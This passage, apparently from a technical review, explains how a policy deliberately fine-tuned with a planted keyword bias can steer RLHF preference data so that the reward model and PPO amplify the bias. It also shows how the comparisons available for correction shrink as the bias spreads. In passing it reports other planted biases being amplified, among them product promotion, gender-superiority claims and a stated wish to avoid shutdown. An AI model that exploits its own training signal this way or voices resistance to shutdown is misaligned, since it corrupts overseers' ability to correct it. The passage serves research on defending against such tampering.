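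The two sides also measure different things, since one tracks whether the policy improves and the other tracks self-bias, which compares the judge's scores with actual quality. A policy can improve under a judge that stays the same or gets slightly worse, as in the later rounds of meta-rewarding, provided the judge still ranks most pairs correctly. These studies mostly compare reward models trained with all human labels or with none. Intermediate shares of human labels remain largely untested, although the calculation predicts that soft and hard labels behave very differently there.

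### When the policy writes the comparisons

Errors can also grow when a reward model never trains on its own verdicts. In ordinary RLHF, all the labels come from outside the reward model, but the policy generates the responses that annotators compare and so determines which comparisons they can make.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy to exploit this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. They then followed the usual steps: the policy wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them in place of human annotators, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a training pair.

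In 41.2% of the pairs, the preferred response mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of human annotators gave similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%. These choices were reasonable because the responses with the keyword were better. But a preference label does not record the reason for the choice, so the reward model also learned to give higher scores for the word itself.

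In a further test, the researchers separated the effect of the word "AI" from that of quality by writing pairs of responses with similar content, one with the word and one without. GPT-4.1 preferred the version without it 79.4% of the time. The reward model was trained on GPT-4.1's rankings, and those labels were sound, but it gave the higher score to the version with "AI" 76.9% of the time.

PPO then raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Picking the best of 16 responses, without further training the policy, raised it from 20% to 60%. This selection also amplified nine other planted biases, including promotion of Tesla, claims that one gender is superior, and a stated wish to avoid being shut down.

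The bias grows mainly because it is linked to quality in the policy's responses. Selection increased the bias even with outside reward models that did not favor the keyword, because choosing good responses meant choosing ones that contained it. When Hahm and colleagues made responses with and without the keyword about equally good, the amplification disappeared. A policy without a deliberately planted link would be at risk to the extent that its better answers happen to share an unwanted habit.

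Collecting fresh preferences from the updated policy might seem to be the remedy. The paper tested this and several specialised reward models, and none fully solved the problem without lowering response quality. A short calculation suggests one reason. If a share p of responses contains the keyword, a random pair includes one response with it and one without it with probability

2p(1 − p)

When half the responses contain a word that the reward model is suspected of overvaluing, 50% of randomly drawn pairs have the word in only one response. This share falls to 18% when 90% of responses contain the word, and to 2% at 99%. Once every response contains it, annotators can no longer show through their choices that they prefer responses without it. Comparisons that could correct the reward model then have to come from elsewhere, such as pairs that people write to differ only in whether they contain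 the word.
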